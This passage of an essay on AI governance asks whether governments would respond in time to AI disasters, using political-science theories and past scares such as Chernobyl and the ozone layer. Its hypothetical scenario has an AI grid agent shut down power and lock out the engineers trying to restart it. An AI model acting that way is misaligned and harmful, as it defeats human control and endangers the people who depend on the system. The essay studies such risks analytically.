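One available response was to require utilities to take basic security measures. The Environmental Protection Agency had tried to do this under President Biden but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

The group that set the criteria had expected that anger might turn towards a foreign rival, or that people would want more AI for defence. But its test for backlash reflects its belief that only a halt to development would be adequate. These attackers exploited badly protected equipment, and better protection may be the right response even if it does nothing about loss of control. The attacks also did little damage, so they are weak evidence of how people would react if hackers left a large city without water for a month.

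#### A pandemic

An AI-assisted pandemic would be far more visceral, sudden and unexpected, but people might never learn that AI was involved. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and a virus designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. The best evidence could be an AI company's chat logs, but the company might have deleted them or prefer to hide them, and a careful attacker would avoid monitored models.

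A backlash against AI would also be doubtful, because doctors and vaccine developers would be using AI to fight the disease. Any response could come late, since a severe pandemic could occupy governments completely while AI development continued at almost its previous speed.

### Alarm that speeds AI up

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a warning could even strengthen the case for building more powerful AI. They argue that a superintelligent system would leave no survivors to learn from its attack, so any useful warning would have to come from a much weaker system, and people might then learn a lesson about weak systems. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they could say that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick.

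Anthropic made a similar argument in 2025, after it found that hackers had used its Claude models to carry out most of a cyberattack. It said the abilities the hackers exploited were also crucial for defence. This is reasonable, because a water company could use the same kind of model to find flaws in its systems before attackers do. But defensive uses also increase demand for more capable models, so a response that reduces the danger of misuse could increase the danger of loss of control.

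Alarm among military leaders could have a larger effect. If AI-written software allowed one drone to defeat ten ordinary ones, officials who saw this would probably want the software before their rivals had it. One of Soares's critics was encouraged that governments already know how to pay for computing power and impose sanctions on competitors, since some useful AI policies might take those forms. But the same knowledge makes it easy for a frightened government to start a race, which is the kind of harmful reaction that *h* measures.

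This argument relies mostly on incentives and imagined scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a careless country bears most of the harm from its own accidents, which is a reason to doubt the argument, at least for civilian AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe how a poorly aimed response could help. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to them, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster the same way. This is a significant concession, because *r* then depends partly on how many such politicians are in office before the disaster. But officials who want a race could use the same disaster to justify one.

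### Evidence that would count against this view

Pessimists can explain almost any outcome after the event. If governments do nothing, that confirms the forecast, and if they act, pessimists can call the action late or misguided. To make the view testable, its supporters would have to say beforehand which outcomes would count against it.

The clearest evidence against the pessimists would be a government that restricted the development of the most capable AI systems before AI had killed large numbers of people, even though the restriction seriously hurt its own leading companies. The restriction would also have to last, for example through a change of government or news that a rival was catching up. More money for water utilities would not count, because pessimists already expect measures like that. Two rival powers responding to an incident by accepting limits that each could verify would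 be even stronger evidence, since pessimists expect them to race.

Companies could also provide evidence if, after an incident, a developer withdrew a profitable model, found the cause and showed that its next model did not have the same fault. That would resemble NASA's response to Apollo 1 much more closely than Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies can manage.

Soares's own comparison can also be tested. In 2022, a reader asked whether he would become more hopeful if governments restricted gain-of-function research within a year. In a note to their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop publicly funding such research, though they saw little or no global coordination. That is more than "approximately nothing", but it came about five years after the pandemic began. A similar delay with AI would be acceptable only if more than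 five years separated the first clear sign of danger from the point after which acting no longer helps.

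## The view from political science: the response depends on conditions

Political scientists have spent decades studying why some disasters change the law and others that are just as bad do not. Few of them would predict whether societies will act in time without first knowing the conditions, such as whether a workable bill already exists, who would have to pay for it, and whether people can see what caused the harm.

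Naming the conditions can show that two forecasters with different estimates of *r* agree about how governments behave and disagree only about how likely an accident is. Suppose both think an adequate response has a 60% chance if an early AI accident is visible and plainly caused by AI, and a 10% chance otherwise. If one thinks such an accident is 80% likely to happen in time, that forecaster should put *r* at 50%. If the other thinks it is 20% likely, that forecaster should put *r* at 20%.

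A hypothetical incident helps to compare the theories. One January, an American grid operator is using an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, to balance a region's electricity supply. The agent's instructions include protecting the equipment from damage. It shuts down the grid and locks out the engineers who try to restart it. Five million people lose power for a week and about 200 die, most of them from cold. Investigators need ten days to establish that no hacker or foreign government was involved. The scale is realistic, since a winter storm in Texas in February 2021 cut off power to more than 4.5 million homes, and the state counted 246 deaths.

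### Legislatures and regulators

John Kingdon's account of how problems reach the top of a government's agenda is probably the most widely used. In the late 1970s he interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport policy, and in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three "streams" that run mostly independently. People notice problems, specialists work on proposals whether or not anyone wants them yet, and the political mood shifts with elections and campaigns. A policy window is a short period when the three streams come together and large change becomes possible. Someone still has to use the window, usually an advocate who already has a proposal and presents it as the solution to a current problem. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who have developed Kingdon's framework, apply it to situations in which "there is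 more than one way of thinking about the same problem".

The blackout would be such a situation, because legislators could blame AI, one careless grid operator, or a lack of spare capacity. If Kingdon is right, their choice would depend largely on which proposals were already in circulation. Something similar happened after the blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A software fault had silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room. But Congress had been considering mandatory reliability standards for the electricity industry since the late 1990s, and in 2005 it passed a law providing for them. The standards applied to the companies that own and run the grid, not to the firms that write control-room software.

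For the same reason, a rule requiring every grid operator to be able to disconnect its AI agents by hand would have a good chance of passing after the hypothetical blackout. Limits on developing more capable AI would need their own bill, sponsor and majority, and advocates would have to secure most of these beforehand.

A policy window can also open too early. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* says one opened in 2022, before most of the truly harmful capabilities had appeared, and argues that it invited attempts to regulate technologies that did not yet exist. At that stage, opponents of a rule can easily call the danger speculative.

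Governments sometimes act even when no proposal is ready. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath, 2025) suggests that policymakers who face an open policy window without a worked-out solution improvise one, for example by applying the precautionary principle and holding a technology back until they know more about its risks. Within days of the blackout, a regulator might order every AI agent removed from the grid. That response would be fast and large, but it would not cover agents in banks or hospitals, and grid operators would press to have the order lifted once the investigators had reported.

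Thomas Birkland, who studied the disasters themselves, defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare and harmful (or a sign of greater harm to come), affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The blackout meets every part of this definition. Many AI incidents would not meet the last part, because a company that catches its own model misbehaving knows about it weeks before anyone else and can decide how to describe it.

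Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the policy response depended largely on organised groups. Seismologists and engineers used each large earthquake to argue for research and stricter building codes. Hurricanes had no similar group of advocates, and Congress mostly discussed relief after them. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended more than a decade of deadlock over liability for spills, partly because environmental groups and legislators had been fighting over the issue for years. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* also warns that the effects of focusing events vary by time and field. A practitioner on a panel described in IAPP's *AI risks are here* similarly said that "it's not always the biggest event" that produces new regulation, and mentioned timing, media reaction and the way shocks combine.

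Kingdon found that crises mostly strengthen worries people already have. He also found that crises mattered more in transport than in health, partly because transport gets less public attention from day to day. Electricity is much more like transport in this respect. The blackout would confirm Americans' distrust of AI agents if they already felt it. Otherwise, many would probably see it as bad luck with the power supply.

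#### Long calm, sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that policy on most issues barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. During the stable years, a small group of officials, legislators and firms controls the issue, helped by its favourable public image. Change comes when that image turns bad and critics take the issue to a court, a different committee or another level of government where the group has no influence. In later work, they examined yearly changes in American federal spending and found many tiny changes, a few enormous ones, and fewer moderate ones than a bell curve would produce. They think this happens because officials can attend to only a few subjects at a time, ignore bad news about the rest until they no longer can, and then often overreact.

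The "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares complained of in 2025 is weaker evidence of a low *r* than it looks, because a forecaster who expects past inaction to continue will be right in most years and badly wrong in the year of the burst. But the burst may come too late, and it may not favour caution. Baumgartner and Jones describe waves of enthusiasm that led to institutions for promoting an industry, including civilian nuclear power in the 1950s.

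Industry lobbying is the main reason to expect the quiet years to last. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a few firms with a lot to lose organise much more easily than a large public with a little to gain. Suppose a licensing law would cost each of five AI companies $2 billion a year. Even if the public gained twice the companies' combined loss, each of about 340 million Americans would gain only around $60 a year, which is too little for most people to write to their representative about. Each company could spend tens of millions on lobbying and still save far more than it spent if it blocked the law.

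The blackout would create opponents who also had concentrated interests. Insurers would face billions in claims, and hospitals and factories in the region would want to know who would pay for their losses. If courts held the AI developer liable, its insurers might demand safeguards that no legislature had managed to require. An industry can also change sides, as makers of ozone-destroying chemicals did once they had substitutes to sell. Forecasters should therefore look at who would bear the loss under existing law, which lawyers can work out at least roughly in advance.

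### Publics

Legislators respond partly to how frightened voters are, and voters judge danger differently from experts. "Perception of Risk" (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, showed that experts' ratings of a hazard follow the number of deaths they expect from it each year, while other people's ratings depend much more on two other factors. The first, which he called dread, is higher for hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and able to kill many people at once. The second is unfamiliarity, which is higher for hazards that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood by science. In one comparison, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

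Slovic also noticed that people treat even a small accident in an unfamiliar system as a signal that worse may follow. A train crash can kill many more people and cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues extended this idea into a general account of why events that experts consider minor can have large effects on society and the economy.

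These findings suggest that 200 deaths in a blackout caused by an AI agent that locked out its operators would frighten people far more than 200 deaths caused by a storm. But people get used to new technology. If the same blackout happened after most people had used agents at work and at home for ten years, they might react more as they would to a train crash. Public fear could therefore fall while the systems become more dangerous.

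The response also depends on who is harmed. *On using crises to shift political will for AI* suggests that the public paid little attention when one AI company's agent hacked Hugging Face, another company in the industry, because it seemed to be the industry's own problem. It contrasts this with data centres, which people can see going up near their homes. People who went without heating for a week in January would see that as their own problem too.

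#### How long attention lasts

Intense public fear can fade quickly. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" in which experts first worry about a problem that the public ignores. Then a dramatic event causes alarm, along with optimism that the problem can soon be solved. People gradually learn how much a solution would require of them, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that caused the problem. They become discouraged or bored, their attention moves to another issue, and the original problem gets only occasional attention for a long time afterward.

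Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if only a minority suffered from it, if a majority or a powerful minority benefited from its causes, and if it was not, or was no longer, exciting in itself. The blackout fits these conditions well. Five million people are about 1.5% of Americans, while a much larger number would be using AI agents and would not want to give them up. As soon as the power came back, there would be no new pictures of dark cities to keep the public interested.

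Some government activity usually remains after public attention fades, however. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on the American federal government by coding 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which it created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade. In five areas where they could compare the years before and after the peak, including defence, welfare and transport, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. Transport is a doubtful case, because their last "decade" covers about twelve and a half years, and the yearly rate was slightly lower after the peak than before it. Their measure also counts abolishing an agency as activity, and it doesn't cover whether the new bodies did any good. Still, the result suggests that short public attention is less of an obstacle than Downs's description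 implies, provided that the legislature sets up an agency while people are still angry, because the agency will have staff and a budget after most voters have lost interest.

#### Paying for relief but not prevention

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) provides the best numerical evidence on what voters reward. Healy and Malhotra combined county results from the five American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal disaster spending. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. To estimate how each kind of spending affected the vote for the president's party, they compared each county with itself over time and removed nationwide swings.

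Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Only money paid directly to individuals had this effect, not collective help such as debris removal. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Even at the most favourable end of the usual margin of error, it would win less than a sixth as many votes as relief for the same proportional increase in spending.

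Yet preparedness was a much better investment than relief. A 1% increase in preparedness spending cost about $6.7 million and reduced later damage by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle over the 1996, 2000 and 2004 election cycles, which Healy and Malhotra define as the three years before each election, so the saving was about $49 million. Each dollar therefore prevented more than $7 of damage in one cycle, and about $15 if one counts later cycles and allows for interest and depreciation. The $7 estimate is uncertain, with a margin of error from about $1.60 to $13, but even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. Over the period, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

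Texas fits this pattern. Federal investigators recommended winterising power plants after a freeze caused blackouts there in 2011, but the state required it only after a deadly freeze in 2021. Living through disasters does not seem to increase people's support for preparedness, either. Americans in areas prone to fires and hurricanes are no more willing than others to support spending on it.

The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* disputes that voters are the obstacle. It argues that legislators underestimate public interest in preparedness and could win votes with it. Both findings could hold if people like preparedness when they hear about it but rarely hear about it before they vote. Politicians could then gain by telling voters what they had prevented, although it is hard to publicize a catastrophe that did not happen.

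Protection against an AI catastrophe is an extreme case of preparedness because everyone shares the benefit, nobody can see it, and it may come long after the officials responsible have left office. After the blackout, a president could expect more thanks for sending each household a $500 cheque than for paying inspectors to test AI systems. But Healy and Malhotra measured government spending, and a restriction on AI developers costs the treasury very little. Companies and their customers would bear the cost, and voters may judge that quite differently.

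### Militaries

For the first ten days after the blackout, nobody would know whether a foreign government had caused it, and the armed forces would have to plan as if one had. If they raised their readiness or began searching a rival's networks, the rival would see this as hostile and make its own preparations. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. Steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, and the other's reaction leaves both worse off.

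Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI agents for computer security meet the second condition, since an agent that finds the weak points in a country's own grid can also find those in its rival's. Once investigators had identified the cause, generals in several countries would also know that one agent can leave five million people without power for a week, and some would want that ability.

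Jervis also explained how states can escape the dilemma, and the blackout could help. Suppose each side assigns a value of 4 to both holding back, 2 to both racing, and 0 to holding back alone. If racing alone is worth 5, each side should race whatever the other does. But seeing an agent lock out its own operators might persuade both sides that racing alone is worth only 3. Holding back then becomes the better choice for any government that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back as well. The incident would have turned a contest that neither side could avoid into a problem of trust, which inspections and agreements can sometimes solve. That would depend on whether generals saw the agent as dangerous to its owner or merely badly configured.

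Their organisations have interests of their own. Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces tend to prefer offensive plans, because these justify larger budgets and more independence from civilians. A cyber command would probably present the blackout as a reason to give it more money and better agents. But services resist weapons that threaten their traditional work. In the early 1950s, American air force leaders who had made their careers in bombers were slow to back long-range missiles. Commanders also dislike equipment they can't control, so an army might buy AI to analyse intelligence but not to operate weapons.

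All this assumes that a government has a single set of goals. Graham Allison challenged that assumption in *Essence of Decision* (1971), which explains the Cuban missile crisis three times, each with a different model. In the rational-actor model, the state weighs its options and picks the best, as one sensible person would. In the organisational model, each agency does what its routines allow. For example, Soviet troops laid out their missile sites in Cuba in their usual pattern, which helped American analysts recognise them. In the governmental-politics model, officials with different goals and unequal influence bargain with each other, and the resulting decision may be one that none of them would have chosen alone.

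In the blackout, a rational government would weigh the value of AI agents against the risk of a worse accident and might well restrict them. An organisational forecast is less encouraging, because each agency would follow its existing procedures. The energy department would restore power, the cybersecurity agency would issue advice about passwords and patches, and military hackers would look for an enemy. These procedures may not cover an agent that nobody has hijacked. Forecasting the bargaining would require knowing who took part, whether the president trusted the commerce secretary or the national security adviser, and which of them had spoken to the AI companies that week.

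Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that Allison overstated the influence of bureaucrats, since presidents choose their advisers and can overrule them. If he is right, *r* may depend heavily on what one or two people already believe about AI when the blackout happens. The response would then be easier to change but harder to forecast.

Several groups have had officials role-play something close to this scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, an American research institute, in which a simulated National Security Council committee had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing Cabinet members.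 Rich Girven writes that the RAND programme has run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, for more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that averages about thirteen players per run.

These exercises can show what officials would recommend to one another and which facts they would ask for first, but they are much weaker evidence of what a government would do. The players don't have to overcome agency routines, answer lobbyists or face voters over their decisions. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

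### How much of this is hindsight

Most of the theories suggest that the response to the blackout would be quick and aimed at whatever people could see. Relief payments would come first, then new rules for grid operators, and controls on AI development would come much later unless somebody had prepared them. The theories conflict most on the direction of the response, since Slovic's work implies strong public pressure to hold AI back and the security dilemma implies military pressure to speed it up. A government could give in to both by restricting civilian agents and exempting its armed forces. Such a law would lower *d* for some kinds of accident but could raise *h*, the chance that the reaction itself causes a catastrophe.

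The theories also disagree about how much preparation matters. Kingdon's and Birkland's theories suggest that governments will do little without a ready proposal and organised advocates, whereas Hemesath expects them to improvise. Researchers could test these predictions against each other by recording what governments do in the year after each of the next few serious AI incidents for which no bill was waiting.

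Much of this work is better at explaining events than at forecasting them. An analyst can always say afterward that a law passed because a window had opened, or that a bill failed because one of the streams was missing. Baumgartner and Jones can describe any year without change as stability and any year with change as a burst. Their pattern in the budget figures is real, but it can't be used to predict which year a burst will come. Downs did not specify how long his stages last. An analyst who can choose among Allison's three models can explain almost any decision.

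The statistical studies are safer to rely on because their results could have come out the other way. Healy and Malhotra could have found that preparedness wins votes, and Peters and Hogwood could have found that agencies disappear once the public loses interest. Birkland's comparison shares some of this strength because it includes hurricanes that changed little as well as an oil spill that changed a lot. But none of these researchers studied a technology that was improving as fast as AI, or a danger whose worst form nobody had seen.

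A forecaster can reduce the problem of hindsight by recording the conditions before an incident. These include whether there is a bill with a sponsor on the relevant committee, whether any public body has the legal right to inspect an AI agent's logs, as accident investigators can inspect a flight recorder, and who would pay if an agent caused a billion dollars of damage. This information would change the estimate of *r* without settling it, and having it on record would make it harder to claim after the incident that the response had been inevitable.

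Nearly all of these theories also come from research on the United States, but a forecast for AI has to cover China as well. Scholars have begun to adapt Kingdon's framework to authoritarian governments, where some of the conditions work differently. A government that controls the news can hide an accident from its public, so officials who know about it feel less pressure to act. It can also restrict a technology without winning over a committee chairman or an industry lobby.

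## What earlier technology scares show

Researchers can check theories of this kind against earlier technology scares. A fair comparison must cover the same facts for each scare: what people knew and when, how long governments took to adopt binding rules, who opposed those rules, and whether the rules fitted the danger. Four episodes from the 1970s and 1980s are documented well enough for this comparison.

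### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and part of its core melted. Two warnings had come in 1977, according to J. Samuel Walker's history *Three Mile Island* (2004). A similar chain of events at a reactor in Ohio ended harmlessly when an operator closed a valve. The engineer Carlyle Michelson drafted a report on how a gauge could mislead operators about how much coolant was left in the core, as it did in 1979. The reactor's manufacturer and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both received drafts, and neither pursued the matter.

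Reform came quickly after the accident. By the end of October a presidential commission had blamed poor training, weak management and a complacent regulator more than faulty equipment. The NRC suspended new licences while it worked out what to change. It ordered clearer instruments, made licensing of senior operators stricter, and expanded the resident inspector programme it had started in 1977. From August 1980 it would license no new plant without a satisfactory emergency plan. Utilities set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because a serious accident at one badly run plant could ruin them all. They also hoped the inspectorate would keep the government out of their management.

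The emergency plans caused the most controversy. The industry and many members of Congress feared that a state could close a reactor by refusing to write a plan. President Carter rejected the commission's proposal to put a single administrator in charge of the NRC, and the commission narrowly failed to agree on a moratorium on construction permits. Even so, the reforms suited the danger because they dealt with the human failings that had turned a minor fault into a meltdown. Safety indicators across the industry improved consistently after the mid-1980s, though some plants still had serious lapses. In 1987 the NRC shut down a Pennsylvania reactor because operators routinely slept on duty, and it stayed closed for two years.

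The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did not lead to a treaty. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) recounts how the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to prepare a convention on nuclear accidents. The IAEA had discussed help after nuclear accidents as early as 1958 and had abandoned a draft agreement in the 1960s as unattainable. Governments still expected a binding text to take a long time, so the IAEA published voluntary guidelines in 1984 and 1985. The accident had released very little radiation and had caused no harm in other countries that might have made the matter urgent.

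### Chernobyl, 1986

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government admitted it only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Again there had been warnings. Malone notes in *The Chernobyl Accident* that concern about graphite reactors, the type used at Chernobyl, went back to an earlier fire. Soviet specialists also knew from tests in Lithuania in 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly raise a reactor's power instead of lowering it, but the designers had not corrected the fault.

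Governments adopted two conventions on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. One requires countries to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how they can request and offer help. Sixty-two states negotiated the texts in about a month, working from guidelines drawn up after the Three Mile Island accident. This fits Kingdon's theory well, since a proposal that had been too ambitious a few years earlier was ready when the policy window opened.

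The conventions were poorly suited to the danger. Norbert Pelzer, a lawyer writing in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's volume, points out that the country where the accident happens decides whether the release matters to anyone else. The Soviet Union claimed in 1986 that no harmful release had reached other states, so it could have stayed silent without breaking the notification convention, which was written in response to its silence. The assistance convention says only that a country "may" ask for help and that others will decide whether to give it, which they could do without a treaty. Cameron (1988), in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, finds that both texts show governments were determined to keep control of nuclear matters at home.

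Neither convention made a reactor safer. A treaty on reactor safety came only in 1994. It covers civil power plants on land, and it relies on governments to review one another's reports every three years, not on penalties. By 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined. Soviet engineers made the most urgent repairs, changing the control rods and fuel in the remaining reactors of the same design. A forecaster who judged the response by its treaties would have missed these repairs, which did the most to prevent a second explosion.

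### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, reacted. The company asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better science, and warned that the industries involved employed 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

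Some of DuPont's customers acted before the government did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed. In 1978 the United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols. Public attention then faded, much as Downs would have predicted. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2 and 4%, and DuPont stopped funding research into substitutes.

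British scientists reported in 1985 that far more ozone was disappearing over Antarctica each spring than anyone had predicted. The image of a hole in the sky renewed public attention to the issue. In September 1986 DuPont publicly backed international limits, and a year later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol.

Maxwell and Briscoe attribute DuPont's change of sides mainly to its commercial interests. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity and little profit. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies could make them, but nobody would buy them while cheap CFCs were available. A lawsuit by the environmental group NRDC added to the pressure. According to the group's *Clean Air Warrior*, NRDC won a settlement that required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide by 1986 whether to restrict domestic CFC production.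 The Reagan administration saw that without a treaty, only American companies would be restricted.

The Montreal Protocol required governments to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. EPA officials had said that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine from accumulating, so the agreement was inadequate as signed. It became adequate because governments could tighten it. Aircraft measurements soon tied the ozone hole to chlorine, and in 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the protocol has since halted 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals. Ozone loss was slow enough to leave time for this correction. An AI agreement that started out equally weak would work only if the danger grew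 as slowly.

### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1976

Scientists restricted early genetic engineering before it had harmed anyone. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after a virologist objected. By 1973 other researchers had found an easy way to splice DNA from different organisms, and in July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked laboratories to suspend certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for experiments they judged riskier, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines.

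The guidelines were binding only on institutions that took NIH money, and companies followed them voluntarily. Bills to extend the rules to everyone failed in Congress in 1977 and 1978, after many scientists lobbied against them. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists kept control of the issue by treating it as a question of laboratory safety, which left out subjects such as biological weapons. The NIH relaxed the rules as experiments continued without accidents.

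The Asilomar precautions probably went further than the danger required, but they were cheap and easy to reverse. Asilomar is good evidence that experts can act on a hypothetical danger. But the researchers who had to stop were a fairly small group who depended on the same few funders and had no products to sell. Genentech, usually counted as the first company built on recombinant DNA, opened only in 1976.

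### From warning to binding rules

| Case | Early warning | Alarming event | Binding action | Time from warning | Time from event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 1977 | March 1979 | August 1980 (emergency-plan rule) | 3 years | 17 months |
| Chernobyl | 1979 (Three Mile Island revives interest in a treaty) | April 1986 | September 1986 (two conventions) | 7 years | 5 months |
| Ozone | 1974 | May 1985 | September 1987 (Montreal Protocol) | 13 years | 28 months |
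| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | none | June 1976 (NIH guidelines) | 5 years | none |

The speed of these responses depends heavily on when one starts counting. Governments responded less than two and a half years after each alarming event, but three to thirteen years after the early warnings listed here. The convention on assistance took 28 years, counting from the IAEA's first discussions in 1958. The last column is somewhat reassuring if one expects an unmistakable AI accident that leaves years to respond. The column before it is more relevant for forecasters who expect no such accident, as are the unusual conditions in the one case where people acted without one.

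### Other alarms

Many computer programs stored years as two digits, and in the 1990s governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more to stop them from misreading the year 2000 as 1900. Very little went wrong. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of this Y2K work had been unnecessary, because countries and small businesses that had done little had almost as few problems. Defenders of the repairs answer that late starters benefited from software that others had already fixed. Some of the remaining faults did harm, including one that made a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Both sides may be right, since a real fault can be cheaper to fix after it appears. Y2K was also unusually easy to organise a response to, because everyone knew the deadline and nobody profited from leaving the fault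 in place.

After a tsunami wrecked a nuclear plant at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, governments chose different policies. Germany, which had extended the lives of its reactors only months before, closed eight that year and passed a law to close the rest by 2022. Italians voted against building any. France and Britain kept theirs, China resumed construction after a pause, and Japan shut down all its reactors but began restarting them in 2015. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, while France drew about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors. Internationally, governments strengthened the existing system of peer review, as the IAEA's *International Legal Framework for Nuclear Safety* describes, but wrote no new treaty. A single estimate of how "humanity" will respond to an AI accident would hide this kind of variation, and the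 responses of the two or three countries with the leading developers may matter most.

Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than people once feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped, as did promises of protection to allies who might otherwise have built their own. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are also difficult and expensive to make, and the plants that make them are hard to hide. Training the largest AI models takes big data centres, which are also hard to hide, but a finished model is a file that a thief can copy.

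Within two weeks of the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people, and many countries later banned human cloning. Governments took decades to ban chemical weapons. They prohibited their use in 1925 and their possession in 1993, and inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the treaty's members had destroyed all their declared stocks. One of Soares's readers recalled Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, saying of such cases that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them. Few people want to clone a human being, and gas is of limited use against soldiers with masks and protective suits, though Iraq and Syria used it on people without that protection.

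The summary is hard to test because, once a ban has succeeded, it is easy to conclude that nobody wanted the banned thing very much. CFCs were a billion-dollar-a-year product, and their makers defended them for more than a decade, but Sandberg reportedly included them because he considered them fairly easy to replace.

### Five conditions and their exceptions

Writers on AI governance have compared several of these episodes. They conclude that a frightening event is more likely to lead to an international agreement if five conditions already hold:

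- existing institutions: a trusted body has the expertise and standing to bring governments together;
- clear attribution: people can tell what caused the harm;
- cross-border harm: several countries suffer directly;
- aligned politics: the governments and industries that matter see an advantage in agreeing;
- available solutions: somebody has a workable remedy.

Chernobyl met all five, at least for the modest purpose of sharing information. Other cases fit less well.

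The IAEA existed in both 1979 and 1986, so having an institution is clearly not enough. Nor is it always necessary. In 1997 campaigners and a group of mostly middle-sized countries completed a treaty against anti-personnel landmines in about 14 months, outside the usual disarmament forum. But the United States, Russia and China did not join, and an AI treaty without the United States and China would be of little use.

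The cause was less clear in the ozone case. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists were still arguing about whether industrial chlorine or a natural process had caused the ozone hole. Maxwell and Briscoe think fear of the hole drove the negotiations. Political leaders may therefore act on a plausible suspicion that AI caused a disaster, although they could also blame the wrong cause.

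The United States, the Soviet Union and others agreed in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 not to put nuclear weapons into orbit. No country had yet done so, and none had been harmed by another's orbital weapons. The treaty is an encouraging precedent for limits on military AI, but both sides gave up little because weapons in orbit offered few advantages over missiles on the ground.

Political alignment can change within a year or two. Few observers in 1984 would have expected the Reagan administration to lead a campaign for an environmental treaty, and it did so partly because a lawsuit and DuPont's plans had changed what American industry stood to gain. This condition also nearly describes the outcome it is supposed to predict, because governments that sign a treaty nearly always see some advantage in it. It is useful only if forecasters can measure it in advance, for example by looking at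 the public positions of the largest companies.

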